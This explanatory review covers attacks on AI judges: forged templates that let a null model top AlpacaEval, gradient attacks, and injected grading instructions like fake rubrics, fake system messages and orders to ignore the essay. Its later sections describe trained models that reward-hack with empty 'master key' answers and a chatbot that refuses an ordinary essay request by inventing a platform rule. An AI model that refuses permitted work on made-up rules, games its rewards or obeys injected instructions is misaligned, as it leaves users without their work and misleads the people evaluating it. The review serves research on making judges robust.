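| Imitated template | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Imitated template and random search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| Best verified model | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6 | 8.96 |

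The null model beat or matched the best verified models on all three benchmarks without answering any questions. Under Arena-Hard-Auto's template, the judge must write its own answer before comparing the other two, which should make an irrelevant answer obvious. The cheat for that benchmark included a forged instruction to skip this step. The MT-Bench result shows that the method also works on pointwise scores.

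An attacker could make this cheating harder to spot by adding the forged section to genuine answers. When the researchers added it to answers from GPT-3.5, they reached win rates above 90% with Llama 3 judges.

### Which judges the imitation fooled

Without the random search, the imitation that fooled GPT-4 hardly worked on smaller open models. Its length-controlled win rate was 2.9% with Llama 3 8B as judge, 0.4% with Llama 3 70B and 0.7% with Mistral 7B. Zheng, Pang and colleagues suggest that these models follow instructions less well and are therefore less likely to follow forged ones, which may explain the difference from GPT-4. They also suggest that larger models may be more susceptible, but the win rate was lower with Llama 3 70B than with Llama 3 8B.

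A separate search for each open model showed that they were still easy to fool, raising win rates to 95.4%, 95.1% and 99.9%. But a string that worked on one judge did not necessarily work on another. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the answer optimised for GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 0.4%, compared with 13.5% for the version without the optimised string. An attacker who doesn't know which model will be the judge would therefore have much less chance of success.

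Keeping the exact template secret seemed to help less. In one experiment, the attacker searched for an answer using four reworded templates, with Llama 3 8B as judge. The resulting answer had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1% under the official template, which the search had never used. But the reworded templates kept the official layout of headings, field names and labels, which the answer imitated, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a benchmark kept its layout secret too.

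### Why length control raised the cheat's score

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. Dubois and colleagues introduced it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) because judges tended to prefer longer answers, and developers could gain places by making their models wordier. In simplified form, it assumes that

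P(win) = σ(q + l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here q is the difference in quality between the two models, l is the effect of the difference in length, and σ turns their sum into a probability. A statistical fit to the judge's verdicts, which includes another term for the difficulty of each instruction, separates q from l. The length-controlled win rate leaves out l.

Removing l lowers the win rate of a model with long answers, for which l is positive, and raises that of a model with short answers, for which l is negative. The null model's answer was short, averaging about 200 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, for example, compared with 662 for the best verified model. Applied to these two averages, the formula gives an l of about −0.8. Because the answer was short, length control raised the win rate of the unoptimised version from 59.5% to 76.8%.

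The correction assumes that the judge compared two real answers and undervalued the shorter one. Here the judge was comparing forged answers, so the null model had no such disadvantage, and the correction gave it an undeserved 17 percentage points.

### Using the judge's weights

Shi, Yuan and colleagues studied an attacker with much more access, who knows the judge's weights and template but not the competing answers. Their method, JudgeDeceiver, targets one chosen question and adds a short string to the attacker's answer so that the judge will choose that answer over any other. Because the competing answers are unknown, the method first uses GPT-3.5 to generate likely ones, then optimizes the string against them.

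The method then minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

loss = −α log P(target verdict) − β log P(answer's label) + λ × (unnaturalness of the string)

The first term makes the judge more likely to write a sentence naming the attacker's answer as the winner. The second focuses on the letter that identifies that answer, and the third favours strings that look more like normal text and are therefore harder to detect. The attacker uses the judge's weights to calculate a gradient, which estimates how replacing each token would change the loss. The attacker then tries some of the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats, with the attacker's answer in each possible position.

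In the first version of the study, from March 2024, the researchers attacked Mistral 7B and OpenChat-3.5 on 20 questions, with 50 competing answers to each. The judges chose the attacked answer in 88% to 93% of comparisons, and in 79% to 87% they chose it regardless of which answer came first. A handwritten sentence of praise succeeded only about 10% to 20% of the time. Pairwise comparison therefore did not protect these judges from an attacker who could use their weights and search for a separate attack on each question.

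In a test on one question with Mistral, the attack was less successful when the judge compared more candidates than had been used to tune it. An attack tuned with four candidates succeeded at least 98% of the time when the judge compared two, three or four, but only 79% of the time when it compared five.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues adapted both this method and the greedy phrase search to AlpacaEval, where each had a win rate of 0.0% against GPT-4. But they replaced the gradients with random search, because GPT-4's weights are secret, and used the strings without real answers. The result shows how much the imitated template contributed to the null model's success, but not that GPT-4 would resist the original attacks.

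### Changes to the benchmarks and tests on later judges

These judges date from 2022 to 2024 and are all now obsolete, so their results don't show how often the same text would fool a current model. But GPT-4-1106-preview, the judge that the null model beat, is still the default in the original form of AlpacaEval 2.0. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software package for running judge benchmarks, lists it as AlpacaEval's judge.

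The null model's creators asked to add it to the AlpacaEval leaderboard in *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (2024), and the leaderboard's maintainers accepted the entry on 23 October 2024.

Arena-Hard has changed more. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the code for version 2.0 uses GPT-4.1 as the judge by default, while the official configuration uses Gemini 2.5 with style control. Style control adjusts the results for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. It addresses ordinary style bias but does not distinguish forged headings from real ones, so protection against a null model depends mainly on whether the newer judges recognise the forgery.

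In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) report a small retest on a somewhat later model, Qwen 2.5 72B from 2024. They replaced students' answers to science questions with fixed texts, including persuasive claims and imitations of the scoring format, and the model rejected more than 90% of them. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not optimise the texts against this judge, and its template included a correct answer and a grading guide for each question. AlpacaEval's judge had neither, so the better result may be due to the template as much as the model.

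Later judges are still vulnerable to attackers who learn their biases. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) tested judges including o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 with an attack that changes an answer's style but not its meaning. In each round, a program picks one of eight kinds of edit, such as a change of length or tone, and a helper model rewrites the answer accordingly. The program uses the new score to estimate which edits raise this judge's scores, while still trying some whose effect is uncertain. The attack needs no access to the judge's weights and is limited to 25 attempts.

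More than 65% of the attacks raised the score, typically by 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale, and style control did not stop them. The best edits differed from judge to judge, so an attacker has to find what works on each one separately. Yang, Hooi and colleagues count any increase over the original score as a success, which is much easier to achieve than winning a benchmark with an irrelevant answer. Because the attack keeps the best of many scores, random variation in a judge's scoring can make a useless edit look effective unless the judge scores the winning answer again.

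## Instructions to the grader hidden in an answer

A writer may be able to attack a judge just by adding a sentence to the answer that asks for full marks or says the rules have changed, without needing the judge's weights, a surrogate model or a search program. If the judge treats that sentence as an instruction, the attack is a prompt injection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro with the first systematic account of the technique. It treats an applicant's submission as a typical carrier for indirect injection, in which the instruction is inside a document the model has to read. The writer can also hide the instruction from human readers, for example in formatting or white space.

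Suppose the answer giving frost as the cause of yellow leaves deserves a 2 out of 5 for its quality, and its writer adds a claim that every answer now earns full marks. A judge can obey the claim and return a 5, ignore it and return a 2, or count the attempt against the answer and return a 1.

### Claims about the rubric, the reference answer and the grader's role

Injected texts differ in which part of the judge's instructions they are meant to replace. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important: You should give me full credits!*, wrote five short texts that a student could add to any answer without knowing the question. One says that a new rubric, or scoring guide, gives full credit to everything. Another says that the reference answer has changed and that any answer now matches it, even a blank one. A third gives the grader the role of a lenient teacher who always gives full marks.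 A fourth replaces the question with a trivial sum, and the last just demands full credit.

A false rubric changes the grading standard, so a judge that treats it as genuine can follow its instructions and still pass a bad answer. A false reference answer does the same in reference-based grading, but should have little effect if the template supplies no reference. A claim about the grader's role changes only how strictly the judge applies the standard. Li, Filippov and colleagues pool the five texts in their main results, so their study does not show which claim works best.

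Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, distinguishes all such commands from "content attacks", which shift the verdict by changing the content being judged, for example by adding an invented citation. A judge may resist one kind and not the other.

### Five judges and a contest

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested injections on five judges released between 2023 and 2025. The judges assessed chatbot answers, replies to search queries and computer code, with 50 items for each combination of judge, task and attack. An attack counted as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison.

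| Judge | Plain command | Rare words, then a command | Command blended into relevant text | Attack improved by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resisted every attack better than the three open models did. A plain command succeeded 63.4% of the time when the judge predicted which answer people would prefer, but only 38.9% when it reviewed code. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that preference judgements are more subjective and so easier to sway.

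These rates probably overstate what the writer of an answer could achieve. Maloyan and Namiot also tested attackers who could alter the judge's template, and the table appears to pool the two kinds of attack. Its average for plain commands is 49.3%, which lies between the 42.3% success rate for commands in the text being judged and the 58.7% rate for commands in the template.

The definition of success also covers a two-point drop, so an injection would count as successful even if the judge lowered the score to penalize it. The exact figures are doubtful too. Each rate is supposedly based on 200 attempts, so it should be a multiple of half a percentage point, but 16 of the 20 rates are not. The large gap between the open and the proprietary models is more credible than any single rate.

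The attack that starts with rare words came from a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. In "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", participants wrote short essays for several judges to score, and an essay did well if the judges disagreed about it. Maloyan and Namiot analysed the leading entries. The winning essay opened with a string of long, obscure words, followed by an order to ignore the essay and report the output of a computer command as the grade. Other successful entries contained orders to give a certain score, and some used code blocks or presented the order as coming from the system.

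Maloyan and Namiot think the obscure words overload the judge and make it more likely to follow the order that comes next. Their own experiment doesn't support this, since the plain command worked better without the obscure words on all five judges. But the experiment counted a changed score as a success, while the contest rewarded disagreement between judges, so an essay that got top marks from every judge would have done badly in the contest. The winning essay mentioned two scores, one near each end of the scale, so judges that followed different parts of it would have given very different scores.

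The plain command worked better than the rare words, and Al Masoud and colleagues infer from this that judges are still fundamentally open to direct orders. The comparison shows only that the rare words didn't help. The evidence of weakness is the success rates themselves, which come from models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Injections in student work

Schools have reason to study this attack because students have a motive to use it and control the text being graded. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tried automated grading on essays from Estonian trial exams and examined prompt injection as one of the risks. They interpret the EU's AI Act as requiring teachers or trained assessors to remain responsible for the final scores in such exams.

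Li, Filippov and colleagues tested their injections with 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. They collected 100 real student answers to each question, and five models graded every answer with and without an injection. The template included a reference answer and a rubric. The researchers averaged five gradings of each answer to reduce noise, and counted an attack as successful if the average score rose at all.

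Besides the five handwritten texts, they tested two more elaborate attacks. In one, a separate language model wrote a text and revised it over several rounds based on how it changed the scores of 20 practice answers. In the other, the answer came after 32 invented examples of graded work, in which worthless or even blank answers received full marks and a glowing explanation. Real grading templates often include worked examples to show the judge how to score, and this second attack exploits that practice without giving any orders.

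Across all the graders and attacks, 56.9% of attempts succeeded, but the rate varied widely between graders. The handwritten texts raised all of Llama 3.1 8B's scores and between 84% and 91% of Gemini 3 Flash's, depending on the set of questions. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, they succeeded in at most 9% of cases. The automatically revised text did no better against Claude, but the invented examples succeeded in 20% to 72% of cases.

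Some graders followed the injected instructions. Li, Filippov and colleagues found explanations in which the grader cited an updated instruction as its reason for a higher score. They also examined the attention scores of Qwen3-4B, which measure how much weight the model gives to each part of its input as it writes. After an injection, the added text received more attention than the rubric, which is consistent with the idea that the injection displaces the real instructions. But the protective instruction that received the most attention was not the one that best suppressed the injection, so attention alone doesn't explain the grader's behaviour.

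*GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a role-play instruction that told the grader to pretend the answer was correct, using seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For four of the five datasets, 42 language models stood in for students and answered mathematics problems. The fifth contained students' answers to science questions. The instruction's average success rate ranged from 38% to 49% across the datasets.

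Qwen 2.5 14B returned the targeted grade at least 98% of the time on every dataset. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which has had no training in following instructions, did so at most 8% of the time. It may have resisted only because it follows instructions poorly, like the small models on which the null model's forged instructions failed. The hidden instruction, an ordinary sentence, was far more effective against the 14B model than a 20-token string optimised with access to its weights, which succeeded in only 2% to 14% of cases.

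These figures are a poor guide to what real students could do, because the researchers added the claim after the entire grading prompt, where a student could not normally write. When they placed it beside the student's answer in one dataset, the success rate fell from 49% to between 15% and 30%, depending on whether the claim came before the answer, after it or both.

### Why the success rates differ

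Deng and colleagues found much stronger resistance in Qwen 2.5 72B, which rejected more than 90% of the attacks. The four studies measured different things.

| Study | Judges | Where the injected text went | What counted as success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot | Five open and proprietary models | Into the judged text or the template | A shift of two points or a changed verdict | 25% to 74%, by judge and attack |
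| Li, Filippov and colleagues | Five open and proprietary models | Into a real student answer | Any rise in the average score | 56.9% on average |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Seven open models | After the whole grading prompt | The judge gave the targeted grade | 38% to 49%, by dataset |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | In place of the student answer | Full or partial credit | Under 10% |

Deng and colleagues' attacks replaced the student's answer, so they had to earn credit with no answer at all. An injection added to a half-right answer may only need to raise a 1 to a 2. The judge seldom accepted a claim of quality in place of an answer, but this result doesn't show how often the same claim would raise the grade of a student's own weak answer, which is what the student would want.

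The labels may also have helped. Deng and colleagues let the judge mark a text as irrelevant or outside the subject, and both labels fit an injection. A judge that can only choose a number from 0 to 3 doesn't have that option. Even with these labels, the judge gave partial credit in 3.2% of cases to one text that praised its own organisation and asked for a high score. In one of these cases, the judge treated the praise as the student's comment on what an ideal answer looks like.

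A reference answer and a rubric are not enough to explain the resistance, because Li, Filippov and colleagues supplied both and their attacks often succeeded. The choice of model probably explains part of it, but size does not reliably predict resistance. Among the Qwen models in *GradingAttack*, the largest was the easiest to fool. On the same collection of science questions, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected over 90% of the attacks in Deng and colleagues' test, while Qwen 2.5 14B gave the targeted grade 99.9% of the time in Li, Zhou and colleagues' test. However, the two studies also used different attacks in different positions, so the gap cannot be attributed to model size alone.

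The definition of success can change the reported success rate even when the judge's behaviour stays the same. Li, Filippov and colleagues count any rise in an average of five gradings as a success, so random variation can look like a successful attack. With GPT-5 mini on the artificial-intelligence questions, the automatically revised text succeeded on 28.8% of answers, but the average score rose by only 3% of the scale, which chance could explain. The handwritten texts, however, raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on one set of questions by 83% of the scale, far more than chance could produce.

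An injection also has more room to succeed against a harsh grader than against a generous one, because an answer that already has full marks can't rise. Li, Zhou and colleagues' measure, by contrast, can overstate an attack's effect, because it counts every reply that contains the targeted grade, even if the judge would have given that grade anyway. On one mathematics dataset, their role-play claim had a success rate of around 50%, but it increased the share of wrong answers marked correct by only a little over 35 percentage points.

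### Newer judges told to ignore such claims

Subramanian (November 2026) tested more recent judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev*. Most were decision models, a new kind of model that answers a fixed question with probabilities and writes no text. The first decision model was Jev, from the company TypeSafe. For comparison, Subramanian included generative judges, which write out their verdicts as ordinary language models do. The instructions told every judge to treat the answers as data and to ignore any instructions or claims about grading inside them.

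The test used 150 pairs of answers from JudgeBench and 150 from LLMBar, which tests whether judges can recognise which answer follows the user's instructions. Subramanian added one of three texts to the wrong answer in each pair. The first was a note to the evaluator saying that someone had verified the answer. The second was an order to choose the answer, written to look like a system message, which developers use to instruct a model. The third was a claim by the answer's writer to have checked every step. Attack success is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

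| Judge | Note to the evaluator | Fake system message | Claim to have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| DReX-Max (decision model) | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 23.3% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
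| Mercury-Decide (decision model) | 49.0% | 1.2% | 3.2% |

These texts almost never misled the Claude and GPT judges. The decision models varied widely in how often they were misled, although they all received the same warning. The generative judges also varied widely once a small one, Qwen3.5-4B, was included. The note reversed 77.3% of its correct verdicts, and the fake system message reversed 42.8%. A warning is therefore not enough for every judge. Subramanian did not test the stronger judges without the warning, so how much it helped them is unknown.

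These low rates are strong evidence that recent large models can resist a simple, fixed injection in a pairwise comparison. They are weaker evidence about scoring student work. A judge that sees two answers can detect that only one contains a note to the evaluator, but a pointwise judge has no clean answer for comparison. Subramanian also didn't adapt the injected texts to each judge, as a persistent attacker might.

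### Did the injection make the judge more accurate?

Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the right answer in 74.6% of pairs without an injection and in 88.1% when the wrong answer contained the note to the evaluator. Subramanian suggests that the judge treated the note as evidence against the answer.

The numbers support this explanation. Before the attack, Haiku judged about 74.6 of every 100 pairs correctly. The note reversed 2.3% of those correct verdicts, or about 1.7. Haiku judged 88.1 pairs correctly with the note, so it must have corrected about 15 of its 25 original mistakes. Some of these changes may be noise, since Subramanian ran each generative judge only once, but noise would not normally produce so many more corrections than new mistakes. Haiku's instructions required it to ignore the note, but the note changed its verdict on roughly one pair in six, mostly against the answer that contained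 it.

That doesn't necessarily make Haiku a better judge, because Subramanian added the injections only to wrong answers. A program that rejected any answer containing an injection would have scored 100% without reading anything else.

The experiment did not test the same note on correct answers. If the note harmed correct answers as much as it harmed wrong ones, Haiku's accuracy on those pairs would fall by 13.5 points, from 74.6% to 61.1%. Averaged over both placements, accuracy would return to 74.6%, with no gain. The real effect on correct answers could be smaller or larger. A fuller experiment would put the note on the correct answer in half the pairs and also include pairs in which both answers carried it.

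Li, Filippov and colleagues added injections to student answers without selecting only wrong ones, so their results hint at what such a test might find. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes lowered its scores in response, by an average of up to 7.5% of the scale on one set of questions. That is a different Claude model and a different kind of grading, but it suggests that the penalty isn't confined to answers that deserve a low score.

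Haiku's low attack success still shows resistance to this attack, because the note seldom got a wrong answer accepted in place of a right one. The rise in accuracy is mostly an effect of where the notes were. A school might take marks from a student who tries to manipulate the grader, but that penalty for misconduct makes the score a worse measure of what the student knows. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a system that scores the detection of injection attempts as its own attribute. Reporting that score separately would let readers see both the quality of a proposal and any attempt to influence the grader.

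The same judges resisted commands but were still swayed by false evidence. In another of Subramanian's tests, the worse of two answers was given an invented reference to a book or web page. This changed 27% to 33% of the verdicts of the Claude and GPT judges, including those that reasoned before deciding. Making the worse answer longer changed only 3% to 6% of their verdicts, so run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain the result. The judges had preferred the better answer in 85% to 89% of the unmodified pairs, so they had made too few mistakes for corrections to account for all the changes. At least half of the changes probably favoured the answer with the fake citation.

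Subramanian discounts a third version, in which the added reference was a quotation, because only 6% of those edits passed a check that the answer's substance was unchanged. The book and web versions passed far more often, though GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, which carried out the check, were also among the judges tested. The warning in the template covered instructions and claims about grading but not citations, which a judge cannot dismiss without deciding whether the source exists and supports the answer.

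## Empty answers that pass, and training against a judge

When developers use a judge's verdicts to train another model, that model can learn to write answers that mislead the judge, even though nobody intends it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the adjustment depends only on the score, if a bad answer happens to score well, the model will write more answers like it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

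GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer with the others written for the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely. If the judge passes one answer out of eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it passes six, each of the six has an advantage of about 0.5. A worthless answer that passes therefore influences training most when the question is hard and few honest answers pass.

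Developers could avoid judges by using a program that checks answers against a reference, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that such programs rejected 14% of correct mathematics answers on average. A judge is more flexible, but a model trained against it can exploit that flexibility.

### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem by accident. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B to compare each answer with a reference answer. During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

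The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases it replied with only a two-word heading for a thought process. Most of the other replies were a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

Zhao and colleagues named such answers master keys and tested ten of them. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were openers, made up of two phrases that announce reasoning and four headings that each mean "solution" in a different language. The team submitted each one as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five datasets. Two datasets have general questions, and the other three are GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder high-school problems) and AIME (problems from a US mathematics competition).

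The researchers tested twelve judges, including two they had trained themselves as a remedy. The table shows the other ten. A false positive is a master key that the judge marks as correct.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst rate for one key on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
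| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Other teams had trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to grade against a reference. The seven general-purpose judges shared one template, with the instruction to answer "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

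When a judge is used for training, its highest false-acceptance rate for any one master key matters more than the average across keys, because the model being trained can learn to use only the key that works best. General-Verifier rejected most punctuation marks but accepted one opener on 87% of the AIME problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted almost no master keys on one set of general questions, but it accepted a blank space on more than half of the MATH and AIME problems. An ordinary meta-evaluation would not have revealed this weakness, since Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on normal answers (kappa 0.88).

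These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have replaced them.

### Does the judge solve the question itself?

Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest master keys, but it was useless as a judge because its verdicts barely agreed with people's. The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

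Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models fail because they solve the question themselves. They had noticed that Claude 4 sometimes compared its own solution with the reference, although it was instructed to compare the submitted answer. Such a judge will output "yes" whenever its own solution matches the reference, even if the submitted answer is only a colon.

If this explanation is correct, removing the question from the template should reduce false positives, because the judge would have nothing to solve. The table gives Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rates with and without the question.

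| Dataset | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR (general) | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning (general) | 62.3% | 50.1% |

The drop in mathematics fits the hypothesis, but it also fits a simpler one, that a judge shown the question might approve because the reference suits the question, without solving anything. The standard template also allowed only a "yes" or "no", so the judge would have had to solve competition problems without writing any working. On NaturalReasoning, half of the master keys still passed when there was no question to solve, so there must be at least one other cause.

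Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out of the judge's prompt for mathematics but not for general reasoning, where a judge often needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. They measured only false positives in this experiment, not how many correct answers the shorter template would reject.

The benefit of removing the question also depends on the rest of the template. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) also left out the question, but used a different template that explicitly told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the heading that announces a thought process on 86% of mathematics problems. In Zhao and colleagues' test without the question, the same judge accepted it on 12% of MATH problems and none of the GSM8K problems. The studies used different problems, but the gap is too large to treat removing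 the question as a dependable fix.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Asking a judge to explain its comparison might help it detect that the answer is missing. Zhao and colleagues asked four judges to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B's overall false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The researchers changed the reasoning, the number of verdicts and the temperature together, so the results don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

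The mathematics results nevertheless reveal a pattern. Each cell gives the average rate before and after the change.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

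With reasoning, all four judges accepted master keys most often on the easiest problems and least often on the hardest. Without reasoning, the two Llama judges did not show this decline. This supports the self-solving hypothesis better than the results of removing the question do, because writing out its reasoning lets a judge try to solve the problem, and it will succeed more often on school arithmetic than on competition mathematics. Llama 3 70B's rate of 57.4% on AIME is still much higher than its skill at such problems would explain. However, the prompt included the reference answer, so the judge's reasoning may have reached the right number without a valid solution.

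### Training a judge to reject openings

Blocking known master keys would not be enough. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million sentences and words for phrases close in meaning to the three English openers and tried six of these phrases on GPT-4o. One passed on half of the GSM8K problems.

The researchers instead trained judges to recognise answers that contain only an opening line and no solution. They sampled 20,000 questions from an existing collection of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just restates the task, labelled it as wrong and added it to the collection. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on the expanded collection. None of the ten master keys appeared in the training data.

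The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, accepted almost no master keys. The 7-billion-parameter version had an average false positive rate of 0.1% and a worst rate of 2.9%, while the 32-billion-parameter version had an average of 0.8% and a worst rate of 5.4%. The smaller version was also right on 94.5% of the items in VerifyBench, a benchmark for reference-based grading, compared with 94.2% for GPT-4o, so its low false positive rate did not come from rejecting every answer.

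Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading. Multi-sub RM started from the same model as the smaller Master-RM but was trained only on the original 160,000 examples. This training reduced the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the fragments helped mainly in the worst cases, where it cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The test covered only answers that resemble the start of a solution or contain nothing. Zhao and colleagues point out that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, might also mislead a judge. They did not repeat the collapsed training run with a Master-RM as the judge, which would have been a harder test than the fixed list of ten answers because a model in training keeps producing new ones.

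### Which flaw a model finds first

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor predictor of whether a model trained against it will learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues compared a small judge with a version they had trained further to grade mathematics. The further training raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% on a set of difficult cases, and the answers it accepted were also more often correct. But the model trained against this more accurate judge learned to exploit it, while the model trained against the original did not. Their best average scores on mathematics benchmarks were 55.6 and 57.3 respectively.

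Lyu and colleagues explain such results with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share that follow the pattern × judge's false positive rate for it

In one run, the model wrote 256 answers per step. At the start, 2.46% were a lone bracket, which the judge accepted 69% of the time, and 0.66% were the thought-process heading, which the judge accepted 86% of the time. The bracket therefore earned about 4.3 rewards per step and the heading about 1.5. The model exploited the bracket first, at step 40, even though the judge was more likely to accept the heading. Its use of the heading rose sharply ten steps later, and the heading eventually replaced the bracket.

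The researchers ran 36 main training runs with seven judges, and in 12 of them the model exploited a flaw. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6. All 12 runs used hard questions, where an accepted fake answer had about 2.6 times as much influence as on easy questions, as the GRPO formula predicts.

These runs do not show how often a model would discover such answers without help. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and almost never wrote master keys on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it on examples that contained them. Hacking can also arise without such training, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another case, in which a model trained on GSM8K against a small judge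 began to write extra brackets and HTML tags. Its score from the judge kept rising after its real accuracy had peaked.

Some newer judges still accept master keys. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026 on 471 mathematics problems, using 14 kinds of empty or misleading answer, without showing them the question. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone bracket on 84.7% of the problems but almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted the thought-process heading on 1.5%, a one-word claim to be right on 0.4%, and none of the other twelve. A newer model can thus be almost immune or accept one master key on most problems, and a test with only a few master keys could miss that one. The study covered only judges small enough to share a single graphics processor with the training run, so it provides no evidence about the leading proprietary models.

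### Reasoning judges and invented rules

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit on tasks without a reference answer, such as essay writing. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

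The small judges then supplied the rewards for training three chatbots, and gpt-oss-120b assessed the results. Chatbots trained with judges that did not reason eventually received scores close to 9 from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b first rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A detailed scoring guide for each request did not prevent it either, nor did a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. A similar penalty prevented excessive hacking in the GSM8K experiment with brackets and HTML tags, so whether it works seems to depend on the task or the judge.

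For chatbots trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, and rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from one of these chatbots, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked, so the rising scores did not show that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

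One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The chatbot refused, saying that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It then added a marker to suggest that its answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned this request. In its reasoning, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, treated the rule as genuine, concluded that the answer contained nothing adversarial and gave it a 9. The judge's template already included an instruction to give very low marks to answers designed to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the template several times to target this trick, without success.

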